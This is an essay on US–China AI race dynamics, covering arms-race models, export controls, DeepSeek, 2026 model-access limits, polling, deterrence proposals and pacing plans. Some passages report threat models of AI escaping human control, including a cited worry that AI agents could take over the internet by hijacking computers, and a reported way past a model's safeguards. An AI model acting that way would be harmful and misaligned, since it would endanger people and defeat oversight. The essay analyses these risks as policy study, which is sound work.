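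At the same event, Amodei said that selling the chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". His support for export controls is also in his company's interest, because they do Anthropic little harm and hold back its Chinese competitors. A year later he asked for a slower pace of AI development, which Trump's allies called self-serving. A slowdown would hurt Anthropic somewhat, though less if every rival had to slow down too, and a company near the front might hope that a general slowdown would keep it there. The allies' suspicion is a reason to ask who would have to slow down and who would check, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is developing too fast.

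## Does talk of a race make the race real?

When someone in one country says it is racing another, the claim can be false at first and become true because the other country acts on it. Transformer reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage could be a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, though it does not seem to be racing yet. Whether they are right depends on how strongly each country reacts to the other.

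### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, spent his last 25 years looking for a mathematical theory of the causes of war. In his model of an arms race, as Olinick (2024) describes it, a country spends more when its rival does, but meets more resistance at home as its own spending grows. Its spending also depends on the good or ill will between the countries. Richardson was modeling military budgets, but the same equations can describe the money, chips and researchers that a country puts into AI.

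If the two countries' efforts are *x* and *y*, the model is:

- rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- rate of change of *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly each country reacts to the other, *a* is how strongly cost holds it back, and *g* stands for its own motives, such as a grievance or a wish for economic growth. If the rivals are alike, both efforts settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*), provided that *k* is smaller than *a*. If *k* is as large as *a* or larger, costs cannot restrain the reactions, and both efforts grow without limit. With *a* = 1 and *g* = 1, the results are:

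| Reaction to the rival (*k*) | Effort at which each side settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | none (it keeps growing) |

Two countries with *k* = 0.9 make five times as much effort as two with *k* = 0.5, although their ambitions and costs are the same. But high spending does not prove that the countries are driving each other's spending up. If they ignored each other (*k* = 0) and each had strong motives of its own (*g* = 10), they would also settle at an effort of 10, the same level as the pair with *k* = 0.9. To tell these cases apart, we need evidence that one country's actions changed the other's.

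Richardson tested his theory on the years before the First World War. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the increase was larger every year. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) sets out his equation for the combined budgets, in which growth depends on *k* minus the cost term. He concluded that reaction had outweighed cost. But he had only four yearly increases to work with, which is very little evidence about why four governments were arming.

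The starting point can also matter. Suppose two countries react strongly to each other (*k* = 1.2, *a* = 1) but have some goodwill (*g* = −1). If both start with an effort below 5, they gradually disarm, but if both start above 5, they arm without limit. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to the model and finds that a stable balance can break down once the delay passes a critical length. Arming may then rise and fall in cycles. A government that responds to a chip embargo by building factories reacts with a delay of years.

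Countries can react only to what they think their rivals are doing. Suppose *k* is 0.5, but each country overestimates the other's effort by 80%. Both then behave as if *k* were 0.9, and effort settles at 10 instead of 2. If only one country makes this mistake, its effort settles at about 3.5, and its rival's rises to about 2.7 even though the rival judges the other's effort accurately. Exaggeration can therefore create much of a race even if no country's aims change.

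### When it pays to hold back

The countries in Richardson's model react without looking ahead. A government deciding whether to slow down would also ask what its rival was likely to do. In the following game, the American payoff comes first in each pair:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. Suppose the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds. An American president who put the chance at 60% should race, even though he would prefer that neither country did. China faces the same calculation, so if he says publicly that America will never slow down, he gives China a reason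 to race, and China's response will then seem to justify his decision to race.

Survival claims can change this decision in several ways:

- **They can lower trust.** "China will never slow down" is a claim that *p* is close to zero.
- **They can raise the prize.** If racing alone brings lasting dominance and is worth 5 instead of 3, racing always pays, even if the rival is certain to hold back. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust will solve it.
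- **They can make losing look worse.** If the only country to hold back loses 10 instead of getting 0, it should hold back only if it is more than 92% sure of its rival.

Warnings about losing control of AI have the opposite effect. If they convince both governments that the danger of accidents reduces the value of a race to 1 for each of them, the trust needed to hold back falls from two thirds to a half. Calling AI the most important technology in history might therefore encourage either racing or restraint, depending on which danger the listener has in mind.

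In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of American respondents, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with a possible agreement limiting AI. A politician who proposed relying on Chinese restraint would have to persuade many voters, although voters do not make the decision and their distrust doesn't measure how likely China is to comply.

Role-playing games give some idea of how believing in a huge prize affects people. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Strong safety efforts often failed because states that were behind started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance. Players acting as China took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States, while those acting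 as companies were usually the most irresponsible. The players were guessing how governments behave, so the results reveal little about Beijing, but they suggest that fear of permanent defeat can outweigh caution even in people with nothing at stake.

### The missile gap

Around 1960 the United States armed itself against a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and a rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a warhead to America. This made the Air Force's forecasts of hundreds of Soviet missiles seem believable, as did Nikita Khrushchev's boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress to build missile submarines faster and double the capacity for making Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000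 Minuteman missiles.

The Soviet Union now faced a real missile gap, in America's favour. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for it, and the crisis that followed brought the two countries close to nuclear war. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. An American mistake had helped produce the large Soviet missile force that Americans had feared.

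The mistaken belief in a missile gap explains only part of the build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and satellite photographs confirmed this later that year, but the build-up continued. The Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted more missiles anyway. Correcting a false belief about China might likewise fail to stop an AI programme that already had budgets, factories and supporters. Rendall and colleagues compare today's technology lobbying with past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

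### AlphaGo and the first national plans

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The game comes from China, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, in the town of Wuzhen. China's State Council issued its plan for AI two months later.

Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, writes in a Hoover Institution paper that AlphaGo made Western AI look superior, and that the resulting worry was "to some extent" a catalyst for strong state support in China. Kania adds that the first American steps toward a national AI strategy, at around the same time, increased Beijing's fear of falling behind. The plan's references to foreign competition support part of this account. But much of the plan was about economic growth, and AlphaGo's match in Wuzhen came too late to have started work on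 the plan.

AlphaGo's effect on the Chinese military is better documented. The Joint Staff Department, which helps to run the PLA, called for faster progress toward AI-assisted command and cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of what AI could do in command, war-gaming and decision-making. DeepMind had been trying to master a board game, so a company can provoke a foreign army without meaning to, and without its own government having done anything.

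China's 2017 plan also changed what Americans said and asked for. According to Transformer, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the consultancy Booz Allen and CSIS, a Washington think tank, described a contest at least as important as the space race. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. Kania finds that concern about China influenced the calls for an American strategy, which led to the American AI Initiative of February 2019. These examples do not show how much less the Pentagon would have spent on AI without China's plan.

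The military competition is older than AlphaGo or the plan. China and Russia were catching up in sensors, networks and weapons that could keep American forces at a distance, so in 2014 the Pentagon began the Third Offset Strategy to regain its advantage through learning systems, teams of people and machines, and autonomous weapons. PLA strategists then studied the American strategy closely, and Kania thinks it intensified their own efforts. Each military could truthfully say that it was responding to the other, so which one appears to have started the competition depends largely on where an account begins.

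### Chip controls and self-reliance

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department gave China's military modernisation as a main reason, so there is good evidence that Chinese actions contributed. American thinking had also changed. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. He said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, an aim with no obvious stopping point.

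China had wanted its own chips for years. It started its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with about 204 billion, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third, which came after the controls of 2022, was 69% larger than the second. American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 had already made Beijing aware of how vulnerable it was. The 2022 controls therefore very probably strengthened a drive for self-reliance that already existed. In March 2023 Xi said publicly that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment" of China.

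In December 2024, one step in the competition clearly caused another. The United States restricted exports to about 140 more Chinese companies, and the next day China banned the sale to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military equipment. China suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce, so this kind of escalation can be reversed.

Self-reliance is harder to reverse, as Beijing's coolness toward Nvidia's H200 chips showed. A government that has lost its supply will want its own factories even after the supplier comes back, whereas a country in Richardson's model relaxes when its rival does. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently either.

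American companies can set off the same reaction, because self-reliance is easier to defend in China each time an American supplier withdraws. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies abroad. Science and Technology Daily (2025), the science ministry's newspaper, was unsure whether the company had acted by itself or under political pressure, but it concluded that forward-looking Chinese firms "will not pin their future on U.S. AI technology". China's commerce ministry responded similarly to the American accusations of distillation, saying in a statement translated by CSET that Chinese companies had given equal weight to self-reliance and open cooperation.

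The export controls have also led to further restrictions. Because the original rules covered physical exports, Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries, such as from Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm with computing power in Southeast Asian data centres. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China must now identify their users. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the risk of diversion is higher will need additional licences.

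The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, so the cause of this step is unusually clear. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, added the language of a race when he said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

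### DeepSeek in 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

American export controls influenced how DeepSeek worked. It trained the model underlying R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. Although they would have wanted to save money anyway, DeepSeek's engineers have described designing their software around that limit.

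It is much harder to show that R1 changed American policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day R1 was released, but he had promised to do so during his campaign. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, announced at the White House a day later, must also have been in preparation well before. Listing these events by date can easily make the policies look like reactions to R1. R1 gave officials a new argument for things they already intended to do. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies without regard for whether China would do the same.

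Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and opened with a line about a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai at the time for the World AI Conference. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, according to Transformer. This is one person's remark, reported secondhand, but talk could plausibly contribute to a race in this way, by weakening the people on the other side who want restraint. The Chinese government's public response was milder. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity".

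Restrictions can also reduce trust by reducing contact. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist. Officials who never meet their counterparts are less likely to learn that the other side is also worried.

### Limits on access to models in 2026

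On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. The government gave no detailed reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards, and its statement does not mention China.

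The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order had also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries. Anthropic's models had long been officially unavailable in China, as the South China Morning Post notes, so the order can have made little difference to Chinese users' official access. Washington did have China partly in mind, because it feared that foreign military intelligence agencies might misuse American models. But the order was a poor example of a step in a race with China, because it treated British hospitals and Chinese spies alike.

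In the following weeks, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on three anonymous sources. Two of them said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. The founder of the Chinese security company 360 has said publicly that China needs its own Mythos. The American models therefore probably influenced Beijing, but officials worried mainly about what Mythos could do, not about Chinese users being unable to buy it.

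China may also have been copying an American method of control. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing saw Washington working with companies to decide who could use dangerous models and wanted a similar power, which it lacked. Beijing also had a defensive reason to limit access. If a Chinese company released an open model as good at hacking as Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China.

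On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, the commerce ministry partly wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. The proposal is fairly mild, since it leaves out technology that is already public and would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. The ministry did not present it as retaliation. China had also begun to guard its AI companies before the June order. In April, for example, it told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the Chinese-founded start-up Manus.

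Unlike building more missiles, secrecy and technology controls can slow the spread of dangerous abilities, which helps both countries. But they also hide each country's best work from the other, which in Richardson's terms makes each more likely to overestimate its rival. Rendall and colleagues did not yet see such limits on the scale of the nuclear arms race.

### Other reasons to compete

Much of what the two countries do could happen without a race. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the Chinese Communist Party's 2024 resolution on reform set out goals for China's economy and society along with ways to overcome technological bottlenecks, and it led to an April 2025 law promising private businesses stronger rights. A government interested only in beating America to superintelligence would have had little reason to start with such broad reforms. China's pursuit of self-reliance is partly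 domestic policy and partly a response to the race, because bottlenecks do more harm when a foreign government controls them.

Companies also race each other. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" because it threatened the company's search business. In May 2024 DeepSeek set off a price war inside China, and Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%. Both companies were responding to domestic rivals. Competition for customers would probably account for most US spending on data centres even if nobody in Washington mentioned China, though the story of a national race may help companies get permits and avoid regulation.

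The United States and China have a real conflict of interest over Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells it weapons and might defend it. Even if the two countries understood each other perfectly, the PLA would want AI that finds American submarines, and the Pentagon would want drones that sink invasion ships. Taiwan also makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so an AI race would raise the value of an island they already disagree about. Rendall and colleagues think this would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

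Growth and commercial rivalry mostly raise *g*, each side's own motives. Taiwan raises both *g* and *k*, the strength of each side's reaction to the other, because a government watches a possible enemy's weapons more closely than a trading partner's. The evidence for a strong reaction is best for chips, fairly good for military planning and access to models, and weak for attempts to build superintelligence. Talk of a race has probably added to a competition with several other causes, and it could add more if Beijing comes to believe in the prize that Americans describe.

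### Does the race change what voters want?

If talk of a race makes voters less willing to accept regulation, it could affect policy even if it changed nothing in Beijing. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public's view broadly matches the White House's picture of a competitive race. In a June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the US to be the leader in AI (Pew Research Center, 2026).

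But most voters still want rules on AI. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the pollster Change Research. When forced to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans agreed than disagreed. In an earlier survey by the same firm, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so many voters want both safety and the lead, and choose safety only when they cannot have both. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result, though a coalition of artists campaigning for such guardrails paid for that poll.

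These surveys measure what people think, but not whether the race changed their minds. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning polling group, tried to find out by asking the same question before and after people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Afterward, 33% wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points, though two thirds still did not choose that option. But everybody saw the same material, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have guessed what answer the pollsters wanted.

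An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey report published in 2019, gives a different impression. It randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official and said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. It had little effect. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, and it reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, and it also had little effect.

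The experiment cannot isolate the effect of race talk, because the researchers told everyone at the start, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The warning worked with Musk's words but not with Hawking's, so the one clear result may depend on the messenger or on chance. The survey was also done before ChatGPT, when few people had used a good chatbot. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a group that hears nothing about a race.

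The race story probably has more influence on politicians than on the public. Samm Sacks described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America should beat China by out-innovating it, and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A senator can hold that view while most voters want stricter rules, because few people choose a senator for his position on AI. Chinese officials, who read American speeches more closely than American opinion polls, would then think the country is more determined to race than its voters are.

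## If both governments believe survival is at stake, should they race, deter or agree?

Suppose leaders in Washington and Beijing both accepted the extreme version of the survival argument, in which the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the other for good. Each government could then try to build it first, threaten to stop the other from building it, or agree with the other on limits.

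### Racing for a lead that buys time

The best case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make AI safer. A company that is seven months ahead can hold back a dangerous model until its engineers have fixed it, but it would lose its lead by waiting if it were only a week ahead.

If American companies stopped improving their models for four months and Chinese companies carried on at their old speed, the average American lead would shrink from seven months to three. It may shrink by less. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. If copying accounted for a quarter of Chinese progress, Chinese companies would make only three months' progress during the pause, leaving a four-month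 lead.

This argument assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would be willing to use up its lead, both of which Rendall and colleagues doubt. It also assumes that the United States can keep its lead and that coming second would be worse than the accidents that rushing would cause.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind a race and argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put their own survival first and know what superintelligence could do.

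If all this is true, China must see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It would have a rational motive to hack, sabotage or even bomb the data centres before the Americans finished. The United States could escape this danger in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- China might not realise what was at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that governments know what superintelligence could do.
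- The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but it would expect that only if the race was close, and then the United States might lose.

They also argue that a technology able to defeat a great power's armed forces could destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. Rivals could keep up with slow progress, so a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.

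Even if the United States kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have more power than courts, legislatures or elections could check. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably undermine the liberal democracy that Americans had raced to protect, though the country would survive as an independent state.

Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but the three dangers they name (defeat, war and loss of control) do not depend on the prize being real. Some of their routes to war require no superintelligence. A weaker nuclear power losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Hackers might also secretly disable one side's weapons before a crisis, so that both governments went to war expecting to win.

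A supporter of racing could dispute each of these dangers:

| Danger | What it requires | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken | racing makes China compete harder | China will compete anyway, so holding back makes defeat more likely |
| Sabotage or war | China dares to attack a nuclear power | China would fear American retaliation too much |
| Loss of control | AI improves faster than methods of control | a careful leader can solve the problem with the time its lead provides |
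| Concentrated power | nobody at home can check those who control the system | American institutions would hold, and Chinese control would be worse |

The reply about being overtaken is somewhat convincing, because American pressure has so far pushed China much more clearly toward making its own chips than toward pursuing superintelligence. The reply about control is weaker, because a leader needs time to be careful and would have very little in a race that a few months might decide.

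Supporters could also avoid the trap by giving up one of its assumptions. If superintelligence would not bring a decisive advantage, China has no reason to bomb data centres. The United States can still compete for a general technological lead, as Katzke and Futerman accept, but it no longer has a reason to put winning ahead of almost everything else. If China's leaders do not realise what superintelligence could do, they are unlikely to attack or to try to build it first, so the United States can take its time.

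Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might try a cyberattack or a limited strike, gambling that Washington would not start a nuclear war over a data centre. This is believable for cyberattacks, which states already routinely carry out against each other, but much less so for missiles, since no nuclear power has ever bombed another's mainland industry.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this danger in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Under MAIM, each great power threatens to disable any rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone. Because the threat is believable, nobody tries, and the rivals improve their AI slowly while watching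 each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that great powers will behave like this by default, and that governments should make the arrangement more stable.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate of each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
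2. If so, China will act to stop it, and delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the strategy works as intended. The same numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
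| China expects to, but does not act effectively | 28% |
| China acts, and the United States keeps going | 17% |
| China acts, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The estimates are guesses, but if they are right, two out of five effective Chinese campaigns would end with the US government still building superintelligence after being attacked. Some of those campaigns would involve only hacking. Delaney's list of possible actions escalates from hacking to secret sabotage of cables and power lines, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear explosions, which Delaney considers much less likely than hacking.

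A government also has to know when to act, and unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, there is no clear moment when an AI project becomes a bid for superintelligence. A company could add chips every week without any single addition seeming to justify an attack. AI that designs its own successors is the most obvious warning sign, but it also develops gradually. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down.

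China might miss the warning. Many influential Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might dismiss an American project that was about to succeed. A sudden discovery could also surprise spies who had followed the project closely.

Timing further weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A submarine can retaliate days after an attack, and everybody knows it can, so its captain does not need to hurry. But sabotage is useless once the rival has built superintelligence, so a government unsure how much time it had left would be tempted to strike early, perhaps against a project years from success.

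It is also unclear whether attacks would work. Bombs can destroy chips and power stations, but the developer may keep copies of its model elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they trained it. The United States could move its work underground or spread it over many sites, but this would take years, and today the chips are in a fairly small number of large buildings. Saboteurs could also tamper with a model, or just claim they had, and the American military might then be afraid to rely on it.

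People who favour MAIM would have to make American AI easier to attack. Delaney says they could build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the best computer security, so that a rival could monitor the work and disable it without missiles. But thieves could exploit the same weaknesses. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, so it is unlikely to leave those weaknesses in place deliberately.

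If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect a country even from a rival with superintelligence, China would not need to carry out such attacks. But China would act on what its leaders believed, and there is little public evidence that they expect superintelligence to disarm them. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning that an open bid for superintelligence might provoke attacks than as a plan either government could rely on.

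### The proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026).

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

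He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or attack anyone and researchers could have learned little from them. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

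1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with attention to how they would check compliance.

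In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei explained that the third step means working with China on safety while keeping the export controls. He still opposed a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks what China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would defeat a country with strong factories, energy supplies and allies. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make those strengths irrelevant, we cannot assume that the United States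 would still control it.

Amodei's claim is easier to defend if it means only that a Chinese lead would leave Americans worse off. For instance, China could find flaws in American software before Americans did. But this weaker claim would not justify accepting a serious risk of losing control of AI to stay ahead.

Amodei's plan has been criticized both by people who want to race and by people who distrust the companies. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei conceded much of this objection in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, when he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies down. He now proposes to avoid that by denying China the chips it would need to catch up.

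But the chip controls also make his third step harder. China would be accepting limits on its AI while the United States restricted its supply of chips, and Chinese leaders could see this as agreeing to stay in second place. A leader who thought national survival depended on AI would be the least likely to accept those terms.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race leads to dangerous shortcuts, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial stake is a good reason for a government to set the pace instead of a company, and Amodei does ask for laws.

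Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

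They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and one that correctly predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

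Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A model trained this way could become much better at hacking without getting better at predicting text.

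Limits of this kind would stop the leading companies first. If American companies reached a limit seven months before Chinese ones and needed a year to prove their safeguards, Chinese companies that had not signed up could overtake them in the meantime. OpenAI's proposal therefore needs either Chinese participation or limits that American companies can satisfy before Chinese companies catch up.

### What the two governments have agreed

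American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Joe Biden left office, although he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi revived the idea of regular talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026.

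The most solid agreement dates from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. In nearly identical words, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents it alongside the version from China's State Council.

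The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had decided to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text still called it AI. The difference has no practical effect, but it shows why an agreement is safer to rely on when both governments have published it.

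Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, had urged both governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. The governments' published statements on the dialogue and the channel do not mention any such discussion.

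Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the new dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

Afterwards, Bessent described a different achievement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he gave two versions of it in one interview. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The difference matters because a warship may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. Letting a computer fire on its own would break the first version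 but probably not the second.

According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Reports of a broader deal are even less certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but does not list any.

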